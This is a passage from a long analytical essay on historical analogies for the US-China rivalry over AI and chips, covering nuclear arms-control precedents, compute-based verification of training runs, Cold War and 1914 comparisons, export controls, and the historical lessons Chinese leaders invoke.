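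A closer precedent is an agreement of September 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Such an agreement requires a government to admit a failure. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986 until two days later, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. An AI accident may leave no such trace abroad, so a government could often keep it secret.

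Regular contact between the US and China might help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiations over export controls. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, partly because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Even sharing test methods could be risky, because a good test for whether a model can help build a weapon may also show how to get that help.

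### Does the comparison need a close match?

None of the four arrangements can be applied to AI unchanged, but Hatz still sees some use in the comparison. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works on AI governance that drew explicitly on nuclear history, and kept the 43 that examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth and made recommendations. These works fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

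In Hatz's view, these works use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar. They draw on it for concepts, such as deterrence and stability, and for warnings, including about successful nuclear policies that would fail for AI because AI is different. Serious people also once proposed international ownership of atomic energy, and that precedent makes equally bold proposals for AI easier to discuss.

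The argument is right about surface similarity but understates how much the warnings depend on causes. Someone who says that inspection worked for plutonium but won't work for software has to know why it worked for plutonium. The claim about bold proposals is weaker. The Baruch Plan shows that a government once made such an offer, not that the offer was a good idea, so citing it to make a similar scheme respectable uses the analogy as justification. The selection of sources also matters, because a search for authors who draw lessons from nuclear history will mostly find people who think there are lessons to draw.

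Horowitz and Kahn think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is harmful. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They add that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. They would rather work through bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the US Food and Drug Administration.

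The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hatz reports that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and the works on domestic regulation borrow from aviation and medicine as well as nuclear power. The two sides do disagree about how much attention the analogy deserves. Horowitz and Kahn think time spent on nuclear-style schemes takes time away from practical ones. Hatz thinks policymakers will use the comparison whatever scholars do, so scholars should examine it. Neither has evidence on how officials spend their time.

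Horowitz and Kahn are thinking of AI in bank loans, consumer products and ordinary military work, while many of the writers Hatz reviews worry about a few frontier models that could cause a catastrophe. Aviation standards are a good model for ordinary uses of AI, because no country gains from unsafe airliners, but a poor model for a race in which a government might gain a lot by cheating. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

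An agreement on frontier AI requires the dangerous work to depend on something that outsiders can see and measure. AI's many uses don't by themselves rule this out. Electricity also has many uses, and a power company can still tell which customers use a lot of it.

### What inspectors could count

Even for nuclear weapons, verification was partly political. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government would accept, and, as *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out, neither came from a technical expert. Opponents of a ban could always argue that a country might cheat by muffling an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which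 was possible but difficult. The treaty signed that August banned tests everywhere except underground.

Later nuclear inspectors had easier tasks. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent test for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet offer evidence of a model's dangers that other experts would all accept.

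| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium and enriched uranium, by weight | Advanced chips |
| Visible equipment | Missile silos | Large data centres and their power supply |
| Activity to detect | Explosions, from seismic waves | Training runs, from computing records |
| Telling banned from permitted | Neutron patterns | No accepted method |
| Hard to catch | Small or muffled tests | Copied models, scattered or more efficient training |

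The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) calls it a category error to apply the counting and capping of arms control to AI, where countries compete over inputs such as computing power and energy. But nuclear safeguards also count an input, and Daley proposes doing the same with computing power. In Daley's example, the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Data centres would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips. Chips might eventually certify how their owners had used them without revealing the computations themselves.

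Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 10²⁷ operations and that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is a realistic speed. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 116 days, which gives inspectors time to notice. A site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years, so inspectors might ignore it. But ten such sites working together would also take about 116 days, and inspectors can rule this out only if they know how the sites are connected and what passes between them. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability, a developer can train an equally capable model under the threshold without breaking any rule. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time on each problem.

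The records used to check the connections also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power and how its best laboratory works. Daley argues that efforts to solve this problem tend to make it worse. A government that fears spying shows inspectors less, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI makes the inspectors more capable, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same data.

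This seems a more serious obstacle than the general-purpose nature of AI. It also affects how long counting chips will be useful. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, though he was defending the export controls at the time. If he is right, inspectors could rely on counting chips for longer than Horowitz and Kahn expect. But China might well see a system for tracking chips as another American restriction.

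Daley does not claim that the two countries are ready for such an agreement. It would give them warning but would not limit what they build, and it makes sense only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expects this would want to hide its progress. Even a willing government would need to learn of a large training run before it finished, because once the run ends, the developer may already have copied the model.

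Daley wants American and Chinese experts to test what monitoring can detect and what secrets it exposes before their governments settle on negotiating positions. Seismologists began doing this for nuclear tests in the 1970s, and their work became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. That took twenty years, and neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty.

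## Is the US-China technology rivalry a new Cold War?

Many people now think the United States and China are in a second Cold War. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by the term. It can refer to any long rivalry between great powers that stops short of direct war, or specifically to the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991, which had its own causes.

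In *The New Cold War* (2021), the historians Brands and Gaddis had no doubt that the United States and China were entering a cold war. But they thought parallels with the Cold War, such as the sharpening line between autocracies and democracies, were appearing in a very different setting. Brands later told the blog Noahpinion that the rivalry "isn't the Cold War, but it is a Cold War".

The best-known critics of the comparison mostly deny that this is the Cold War again. The historian Melvyn Leffler argued this in *America's Rivalry With China Is Nothing Like the Cold War* (Defense One, 2019), as did Christensen, a political scientist who had worked on China policy at the State Department, in *No New Cold War* (2020). Both accept that the competition is serious, so Brands and Gaddis could agree with much of what they say. The two sides disagree mainly about which lessons of the Soviet-American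 contest still apply, and that depends on what caused that contest and what kept it from becoming a war.

### What caused the first one

Leffler attributes the Cold War to the state of the world in 1945. Germany and Japan lay in ruins, Britain was almost bankrupt, and communist parties were winning 20 to 40 per cent of the vote in free elections in France and Italy. American planners, who did not expect the Soviet army to attack, feared that local communists would bring industrial regions under Stalin's influence. He would then have the kind of resources that had let Germany and Japan fight for years. The United States therefore rebuilt western Germany and Japan. Stalin saw this as a threat and blockaded Berlin, and the Western powers formed NATO.

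China has no such openings. Its neighbours include Japan, India and South Korea, which are strong and wary of it, and the United States has had bases in the region for decades. Leffler finds it hard to believe that building artificial islands in the South China Sea resembles the Soviet absorption of Poland.

Gaddis has long put more weight than Leffler on Stalin himself. In *We Now Know* (1997), he argued that some kind of cold war was unavoidable while Stalin ruled. If the main cause was a ruler who needed foreign enemies, the strength of China's neighbours is less reassuring. Brands and Gaddis therefore ask whether Xi Jinping is coming to depend on outside hostility as Stalin did. The historians disagree about China partly because they disagree about how the Cold War began. Leffler's conditions are easier to check, since Japan is clearly not in ruins as it was in 1945. Judging what Xi needs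 is as hard as judging what Nasser wanted in 1956.

### Ideology and allies

Christensen argues that three things made the Cold War so violent: a worldwide ideological struggle, separate economic blocs and opposing alliances. If any one had been missing, he thinks, it would have been much less dangerous. The alliances faced each other on land, in Korea and at Berlin, and a superpower could arm a friendly government or rebel movement far beyond the reach of its own army. Ideology helped the superpowers find these allies, since most countries had some people who wanted a communist revolution.

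Xi told his party's congress in 2017 that China offered a new option to countries that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. Weeks later he told a meeting of foreign political parties that China did not export its model. His statement is weak evidence, but Christensen adds that Beijing deals with all kinds of governments and mostly wants them to accept its rule at home and its territorial claims. *The Ideology Trap* (Jo and Weiss, 2026) separates two easily confused questions: whether an ideology claims to be true for everyone, and how widely a government promotes it. It concludes that today's China differs from the Soviet Union in important ways. It also argues that there was no single Cold War, so anyone who compares China with the Soviet Union has to specify the decade.

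Some evidence points the other way. China sells surveillance technology, trains foreign officials in how to govern, and has tried to influence elections in Taiwan. Christensen discounts Taiwan because Beijing considers it Chinese territory, but he says he would reconsider if China began undermining democracy in countries it does not claim. Few others in this debate have said what evidence would change their minds, which is the question Russell Alexander put to the swine flu committee.

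China's only formal ally is North Korea. In 2020, Christensen thought that China's partnership with Russia fell well short of an alliance and that China would not join Russia's wars. In February 2022, Xi and Putin announced a friendship with "no limits", and China has since sold Russia electronics and machine tools that Russian arms factories use. But North Korea, not China, has sent troops to fight for Russia. Christensen's forecast has held up fairly well, though China and Russia are closer than they were when he wrote.

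### Trade and nuclear weapons

The table compares three rivalries, including the one that several historians prefer to the Cold War.

| | Britain and Germany | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between them | 14% of German exports (1913) | 1% of American goods trade (1979) | 16% of American goods trade (2018), about 7% (2025) |
| Challenger's share of world manufacturing | 15% (1913) | 15% (1980) | 28 to 31% |
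| Challenger's formal allies | Austria-Hungary, Italy | Warsaw Pact | North Korea |
| Established power's lead in nuclear warheads | None existed | 8 or 9 to 1 (1962), later parity | About 6 to 1 (2025) |

American trade with the Soviet Union was about $4.5 billion in 1979, one of its better years, or roughly $20 billion at today's prices. Christensen puts American trade with China in 2018 at $659 billion. Leffler concludes that isolating the Soviet Union in the 1940s meant giving up almost nothing, while doing the same to China would damage the whole world economy. China is also the main trading partner of at least 120 countries, according to *The Lamps Are Going Out* in the Claremont Review of Books. They include Japan, South Korea and Australia, so the United States would struggle to form an economic bloc against it.

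But the gap between the two rivalries is narrowing. American goods trade with China had fallen to about $415 billion by 2025. American universities had over 363,000 Chinese students in 2017–18 (Wyne, 2018, *Is This the Beginning of a New Cold War?*) and about 266,000 in 2024–25. The United States and China still traded about twenty times as much in 2025 as the Americans and Soviets did, adjusted for inflation, but the decline weakens the argument that trade will prevent a cold war.

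China has about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States about 3,700. Brands and Gaddis doubt that the imbalance matters, because Khrushchev was even further behind in 1962 and still deterred an American invasion of Cuba. They are more worried about Taiwan, which matters more to Beijing than Cuba or Berlin did to Moscow. The United States is unlikely to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan. If Xi is confident of this, he may think he can invade without risking a nuclear war.

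USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* warns that the Cold War can also give false comfort, since people know the superpowers kept their crises from escalating. One rivalry that ended without a nuclear war is too little evidence to judge how likely such a war was. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy didn't know that the Soviets had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, which suggests that luck helped prevent a war.

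### CoCom and the chip controls

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, an informal body in Paris with no founding treaty. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses that members agreed not to sell to communist countries. Any member could block an exception. Until 1957 the rules for China were stricter than those for the Soviet Union.

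Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, and by the 1980s their industry was years behind. CoCom, the Western system of export controls, made copying harder, but a planned economy might have fallen behind anyway. Some restricted goods also got through. In 1987 Americans learned that a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba had sold a Leningrad shipyard machines for making quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from a Norwegian arms company. Japan and Norway were both American allies and neighbours of the Soviet Union.

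CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls during the Cold War, closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each member decide what to sell, so Washington had no similar committee when it restricted advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China in October 2022. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, calls those controls unilateral and says companies must now comply with several overlapping sets of rules. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict some chipmaking machines in 2023, after American pressure.

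The chip controls have an advantage over CoCom because so few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. They also cost American companies much more in lost sales. Soviet factories were never important customers for American computer companies, whereas China was one of Nvidia's largest markets. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. CoCom's members often asked for exceptions to help their own companies, but a government that takes a share of the revenue is treating the controls as something it can trade, not purely as a security measure.

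China now has technology of its own to withhold. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but would let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

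The Soviet Union had little need for a list like this, because Western companies wanted few of its inventions. Controls in both directions make the present rivalry look more equal than the Cold War. But Chinese AI spreads abroad largely through open release, which the draft mostly doesn't restrict, so the draft would do little to divide the world into two technological blocs.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

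Odd Arne Westad, a historian of the Cold War, thinks the Cold War is the wrong comparison. In *The Sources of Chinese Conduct* (2019), he pointed out that China's relative economic weight was two or three times the Soviet Union's. In *Trump, Xi, and the Specter of 1914* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs, he compares the United States and China with Britain and Germany before the First World War. Layne had made the same comparison in *The Shadow of the Past* around the war's centenary.

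Westad lists many similarities between Britain's rivalry with Germany and America's with China. Britain was declining relative to others but still dominated finance. The British accused Germany of industrial espionage and unfair subsidies, as Americans now accuse China. Britain was also very unequal. The richest 5 per cent owned almost 90 per cent of its wealth in 1910, while the richest 5 per cent in the United States now own about two-thirds.

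Inequality in Britain seems unlikely to have led Germany to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Even the commercial and naval quarrel between Britain and Germany had eased by 1914. German generals mainly feared Russia's growing army. E-International Relations objects that the Anglo-German comparison leaves Russia out, and that nobody threatens China with invasion. It adds that nuclear weapons give today's leaders a reason for caution that those of 1914 lacked.

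Westad's best point still holds. Some German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 because they thought their position would only get worse, and he reports talk in Beijing that China's relative economic influence may now be at its peak. China's population is shrinking and could fall by 200 million by 2050, and some estimates put its economic growth in 2024 at 2 to 3 per cent. If Chinese leaders also come to believe that American controls are meant to stop their country growing, they may decide to act over Taiwan while they can. This causal similarity is weaker than it first appears, because slow economic decline is less frightening than a hostile army.

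Westad also sees a parallel in how great powers treat their partners. In a 2024 essay quoted in China-US Focus' *Time to wake up!* (2024), he wrote that Germany had made a major mistake by standing by while Austria-Hungary harassed its neighbours, and he thought China was repeating that mistake with Russia. This parallel is closer to how the war began than any parallel about trade. Brands and Gaddis, who prefer the Cold War as a guide, also see a similarity to 1914, because the United States has deliberately left its policy on Taiwan unclear and some governments in 1914 weren't sure who would fight for whom.

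### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington, they agreed to set up the AI incident channel, speed up work on military crisis communications and continue with a Board of Trade on selected issues, which had begun operating that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

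Friendly contacts between the United States and China don't rule out a cold war. When President Nixon visited Moscow in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commercial commission and signed an agreement to prevent incidents between their navies, but the Cold War went on for almost twenty more years. Such contacts don't rule out a war like the one that began in 1914 either. British warships were visiting the German fleet at Kiel on the day Franz Ferdinand was shot.

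The tariff truce is more informative because of how it came about. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many weapons. Three weeks later, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China agreed to postpone most of these controls. The United States cut a tariff and postponed a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to many more Chinese companies. The Soviet Union never had this kind of leverage over the American economy. After it invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter stopped a large grain sale to the Soviets, and the loudest complaints in the United States came from farmers who had lost sales.

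Washington and Beijing can therefore hurt each other economically in a way that the Cold War superpowers could not. In this case that made both back down, but it also gives each a reason to depend less on the other. American officials have been funding new sources of rare earths, and Chinese officials have been funding domestic chips. If they succeed, the next truce will be harder to reach.

### Ferguson's route to détente

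Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, makes the most ambitious use of the Cold War analogy. He calls the present rivalry "Cold War II" and wants it to move through its stages quickly.

1. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from August 1945 to August 1949. In the spring of 2026 it gained a similar monopoly with models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software.
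2. China has reason to fear an American cyberattack, and the risk grows the longer it waits, so Xi may decide to act first.
3. His most obvious move is against Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He need not invade. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and leave Washington to decide whether to resist. The result would be a crisis like that of 1962 over Cuba.
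4. The superpowers reached arms control agreements in the 1970s. The United States and China should negotiate now, without waiting for the crisis, and together keep Mythos-level models from spreading.

Ferguson calls the nuclear analogy imperfect, and the years of the atomic monopoly are an odd basis for his prediction. Stalin built his own bomb rather than trying to attack first, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin even though only the Americans had nuclear weapons. Ferguson stresses how restrained Truman's government was and doubts that Trump's would be. But Stalin was not relying on American goodwill, since the United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. China's 600 warheads give it a better deterrent than Stalin had. The new monopoly will also be shorter, since Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within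 six to 18 months.

A Xi who attacks because he expects to be weaker later is more like the German generals of 1914 than like Stalin. Brands and Gaddis point out that Stalin thought time was on his side, because he expected the capitalist countries to fight each other. Ferguson may be right about Xi, but he takes Xi's motive from 1914, the case Westad uses, and the rest of the analogy from the Cold War.

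The comparison with Cuba depends on which country is matched with which, as the Gulf War comparison did for Spellman and Holyoak's students. In 1962 the Soviet Union was supporting a distant island close to its rival, and the United States, which had far more forces nearby, stopped the Soviet ships. In Ferguson's crisis, China would control the sea around a nearby island, and the United States would be the distant supporter. If the outcome followed the same pattern, the United States would back down.

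Whichever country plays Kennedy's part in the analogy, a blockade or customs inspection leaves the other side to choose between giving way and shooting first, which helped Kennedy in 1962. But a deal could not remove chip factories the way it removed Khrushchev's missiles. Seizing the factories might not help China much, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. Ferguson thinks the threat to cut off that support is no longer credible because the United States relies so heavily on the factories.

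He acknowledges where his account of détente departs from history. The Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but he argues that China should want to talk because it is behind. The Cold War can't support that claim, since the opposite happened then. The closest precedent from the years of the US nuclear monopoly is the Baruch Plan, which the Soviets, then the weaker side, refused. China would have to accept a limit that might keep it behind, in return for protection from an attack that it may not think likely.

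His proposal to stop advanced models from spreading has a sounder basis. Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping powerful hacking tools from criminals, much as Washington and Moscow did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing such models, and its October draft does not go that far.

Ferguson thinks a Taiwan crisis is much closer than most experts assume, and he rejects the view that Xi will wait for the island's election in January 2028. No such crisis had occurred by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence against his view because he gave no date.

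### What each comparison recommends

Writers who draw on the Cold War analogy still disagree about policy. Brands and Gaddis take their lesson mostly from Kennan's containment of the late 1940s, which relied on patience. They expect China to overreach and frighten its neighbours, and suggest that Washington might one day turn Russia against China, as Nixon turned China against the Soviet Union. Ferguson prefers the negotiations of the 1970s and wants similar talks to start at once. If Ferguson is right that Xi feels time running out, a patient strategy is risky. Brands and Gaddis partly concede this when they recall Kennan's view that containment would not have worked on Hitler, who had a timetable.

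McFaul (2022) compares the two rivalries on power, ideology, interdependence and cooperation, and wants Americans to repeat the Cold War's achievements while avoiding its mistakes. This is sensible, but doing it requires knowing why each policy worked. The Marshall Plan, for example, succeeded in countries with skilled workers and ruined factories, and most countries that China now lends to are in a different situation.

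Those who reject the comparison mostly want to limit the rivalry. Leffler would keep America's alliances and stop the theft of technology while protecting trade, and he would not try to bring down the Chinese government. Christensen warns that asking allies to choose between the two powers would weaken the United States. He notes that Japan traded more with China in 2018, after Washington had started its trade war. Westad wants stable trade rules, technology restrictions only where security clearly requires them, and an agreement to leave Taiwan's status as it is for now. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can the US and China Avoid the Mistakes of 1914?* reports his view that international institutions and American alliances offer ways of preventing war that were not available before 1914.

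### Could the label make itself true?

Leffler fears that Americans could turn the rivalry into a cold war "by embracing a bad analogy". If officials expect a struggle to the end, they will cut ties and build up forces, Chinese leaders will respond in kind, and the two countries will become the enemies they expected each other to be. Christensen denies that the label would be self-fulfilling. He argues that the Cold War needed two camps of willing allies, which US officials can't create by making speeches.

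Christensen and Leffler disagree less than it seems. Christensen argues that the United States can't recreate the Cold War, with its blocs and proxy wars. But the spiral of fear that Leffler warns about can develop between two governments without blocs, so it remains a danger even if Christensen is right.

The record since 2021 suggests that the term "Cold War" matters less than either of them implies. President Biden told the United Nations that September that the United States was not seeking a new Cold War, and a year later his government imposed the chip controls. Robert Daly, a China specialist, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2022 that Beijing also rejected Cold War language in public while urgently preparing for a cold war. He thought Cold War assumptions were already guiding policy, even though experts resisted the phrase. Much of the fall in trade since 2018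 also reflects Trump's broader use of tariffs rather than a cold war, since he imposed them on Japan and the European Union as well.

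## The comparisons Chinese leaders use

Chinese leaders publicly reject talk of a new Cold War, but they make their own historical comparisons. Most come from China's modern history, or from what happened to the Soviet Union and Japan when they rivalled the United States. The table pairs each historical case with a leader's statement and the policy it accompanied.

| Source case | Lesson | Statement | Policy at the time |
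|---|---|---|---|
| Defeats by industrial powers after 1840 | The backward will be beaten | Xi Jinping at the National Museum, November 2012 | "National rejuvenation" |
| "Two bombs, one satellite", 1960–70 | The state can master a technology by concentrating its resources | Xi in Wuhan, April 2018 | Replacing foreign chips |
| Soviet collapse, 1991 | A party that lets others discredit its history will lose power | Xi to new Central Committee members, January 2013 | Tighter control of ideology and the army |
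| Plaza Accord, 1985 | Don't let Washington set your exchange rate | Premier Wen Jiabao, March 2010 (without naming the accord) | A slow rise in the yuan |
| War with Japan, 1937–45 | A weaker country can win by outlasting its enemy | The Politburo, July 2020 | Relying more on the home market |
| Korean War, 1950–53 | Fighting back earns peace and respect | Xi on the war's anniversary, October 2020 | Resisting American pressure on trade and technology |
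| Athens and Sparta, fifth century BC | Rising and ruling powers can blunder into war | Xi to Donald Trump, May 2026 | "Constructive strategic stability" |

### The backward will be beaten

The slogan echoes a 1931 speech in which Stalin said that old Russia had suffered continual beatings because it was backward. In China it refers to the century after 1840, when Britain, and later other powers including Japan, forced the country to open its ports and give up territory.

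In June 2014 Xi told the science academies a more specific story to argue that research is useless until people apply it. In 1708 the Qing court had Jesuit missionaries start mapping the empire, and the finished map was among the best in the world. The court kept the map secret, but the missionaries published their data in Europe, and for a long time Europeans knew China's geography better than the Chinese did.

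That is a better lesson than the slogan, because backward technology explains only some of the defeats. When Japan attacked in 1894, China had two German-built battleships larger than any Japanese ship. It lost partly because its regional navies did not fight together and its ships were short of good ammunition. Japan had been no more advanced than China when American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s.

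Chinese historians have said similar things, at some risk. In January 2006 Yuan Weishi argued in *Freezing Point*, a supplement of the *China Youth Daily*, that school textbooks ignored the Qing court's own blunders in the Second Opium War. The authorities suspended the supplement within weeks.

The slogan also fits China less well than it once did. Xi called China one of the economies whose innovative capacity is rising fastest in a New Year's Eve address reported in Fortune's *Xi touts China’s AI, chip wins in triumphant New Year’s speech* (2025). By mid-2026 he was offering China's industrialisation as a model for developing countries, according to PBS's *Xi touts China's rapid industrialization as model for developing nations*.

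### Two bombs, one satellite

China tested a ballistic missile in 1960, an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. (The Chinese word for "bomb" here also covers missiles.) From 1962 a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai could draw people and materials from any ministry.

Speaking in Wuhan on 26 April 2018, Xi recalled the programme. Ten days earlier, Washington had banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Xi said China had tightened its belt and gritted its teeth, and had succeeded because its system can concentrate on big tasks. In a speech to the science academies, Xi (2024) called for turning "the advantages of our system into competitive advantages" in science and technology.

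The modern version is the "new-type whole-nation system", in which companies and markets do part of what ministries did in the 1960s. In the *People's Daily*, Zhang and Huo (2025) quote Xi's instruction to use this system for AI. According to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi had also stressed domestic chips and software that April, at the first Politburo study session on AI since 2018.

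The usual account of China's nuclear and missile programmes exaggerates the country's self-reliance. Soviet advisers helped with both until Moscow withdrew them in 1959 and 1960, and 21 of the 23 scientists whom the government honoured in 1999 had studied abroad. Burnham and Fixler attribute the American bomb to talent and basic research, an explanation that also fits China's bomb. They think China is now applying that lesson to AI.

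A weapons programme is also a poor comparison for chipmaking, because an atomic bomb has to work but doesn't have to compete on price. A chip factory has to make millions of nearly perfect chips at a price customers will pay, then do it again a few years later with smaller circuits.

China's own record is a good test because the same government tried to build nuclear weapons and chips at the same time. It built a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first atomic test, but it could not make ordinary chips in quantity. Chinese researchers made an integrated circuit in 1965, only seven years after the first American one. But in 1977 the physicist Wang Shouwu told Deng Xiaoping that China's 600-odd semiconductor factories together produced a tenth as much in a year as one large Japanese factory did in a month.

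The recent record is more mixed. A Wuhan chip company that planned to spend 128 billion yuan collapsed in 2021 without making a commercial chip. But in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor made in China on foreign machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret state project had built a prototype of the lithography machine needed for the most advanced chips, though it had not yet made a working chip. Developing one such machine is closer to developing a bomb than creating a whole industry is. The comparison also works better if Beijing only wants enough chips for its army and a few large models, because then it can ignore the price.

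The match is worse for AI itself. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) points out that AI, unlike the technologies in earlier state plans, has so many uses that private companies and start-ups lead its development. DeepSeek is one such company. Pan Yunhe, the computer scientist who led the study behind China's national AI plan, used a more suitable comparison. His *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) concluded from Japan's failed fifth-generation computer project that innovation and software should drive AI, with hardware in support. Even so, in February 2017 the government added AI to a list of state megaprojects that included jet engines and a deep-sea station.

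### The Soviet collapse and the Plaza Accord

Mao measured China against the Soviet Union long before the Soviet collapse. Li (2000) finds in *毛澤東的安全戰略思路及其轉變 1964–65* that he used the Soviet Union as a reference point in almost every major decision.

Later leaders took opposite lessons from the Soviet Union's collapse. In early 1992 Deng argued that the party had survived the protests of 1989 because reform had made people better off, and he called for faster reform. In December 2012, in remarks that leaked, Xi complained that nobody in the Soviet Union had been man enough to resist the collapse. A month later he stressed that the Soviet party had let people repudiate Lenin, Stalin and its whole history, and had lost control of the army.

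Chinese specialists have disagreed for decades about why the Soviet Union collapsed. Li Shenming of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a documentary blaming leaders from Khrushchev to Gorbachev for betraying the party's principles. Lu Nanquan, an economist at the same academy, blamed the rigid economic model they had inherited from Stalin. If Lu is right, a party that tightens control while its economy stagnates is repeating the Soviet mistake. The Soviet case alone can't settle the argument, because ideological belief, economic output and control over the republics all declined in the same few years.

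The comparison with the Plaza Accord is easier to test. In the version popular in China, Washington used the accord to cripple Japan, a rival. In September 1985 the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain agreed to push down the dollar. The yen roughly doubled against the dollar by the end of 1987, Japan's central bank cut interest rates to help exporters, and share and land prices soared and then crashed.

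West Germany signed the same agreement, and the mark rose almost as much, but Germany had no comparable bubble, so the damage in Japan probably came more from its response than from the exchange rate. As early as 2003, the Chinese economist Yu Yongding was warning China against an exaggerated fear of a stronger yuan. When Wen Jiabao resisted American pressure over the currency in March 2010, protecting China's export factories was reason enough, even without the Japanese precedent.

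### Protracted war

In his 1938 lectures, published as *On Protracted War*, Mao predicted that the war with Japan would move from Chinese retreat to stalemate to counter-attack. In July 2020 the Politburo said that many of China's economic problems were long-term and that officials had to see them as a protracted war.

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, invoked the Korean War more bluntly in April 2025, when Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. She posted a film of Mao Zedong saying in 1953 that the war would last as long as the Americans wanted. China raised its own tariffs to 125 per cent, and in May both governments cut theirs.

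China did hold out, but its control of rare earths probably explains this better than Mao's strategy does. The lectures were also only half right. China survived the retreat and the stalemate, but the United States and, in the last days, the Soviet Union did most to force Japan's surrender. China has no such ally to help it win a trade war.

### Xi and the Thucydides trap

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Graham Allison named this pattern the Thucydides trap. In a 2017 book he counted 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

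In Seattle in September 2015, Xi said the Thucydides Trap did not exist, though great powers might create one by repeatedly miscalculating. In Beijing on 14 May 2026, he asked Trump whether their countries could overcome it, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He then proposed "constructive strategic stability", with competition kept within limits, and warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to clashes.

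Xi was speaking to an audience when he asked the question. He raised it in his opening remarks, before Trump had spoken, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) notes that Xi often quotes ancient Chinese maxims and poems but this time chose a term coined by an American.

Like the Gulf War comparisons, this one also gives each country a role. If China is Athens, the United States is Sparta, the anxious power whose position is slipping. Trump noticed this and wrote afterwards that Xi had "very elegantly" called America a declining nation, which Trump said had been true two years earlier, according to the International Bar Association's *Xi-Trump summit suggests parity between the ‘great powers’*. Blaming the ancient war on Sparta's fear puts most of the burden of avoiding a new one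 on Washington, while emphasising how Athens treated smaller cities would put more of it on Beijing.

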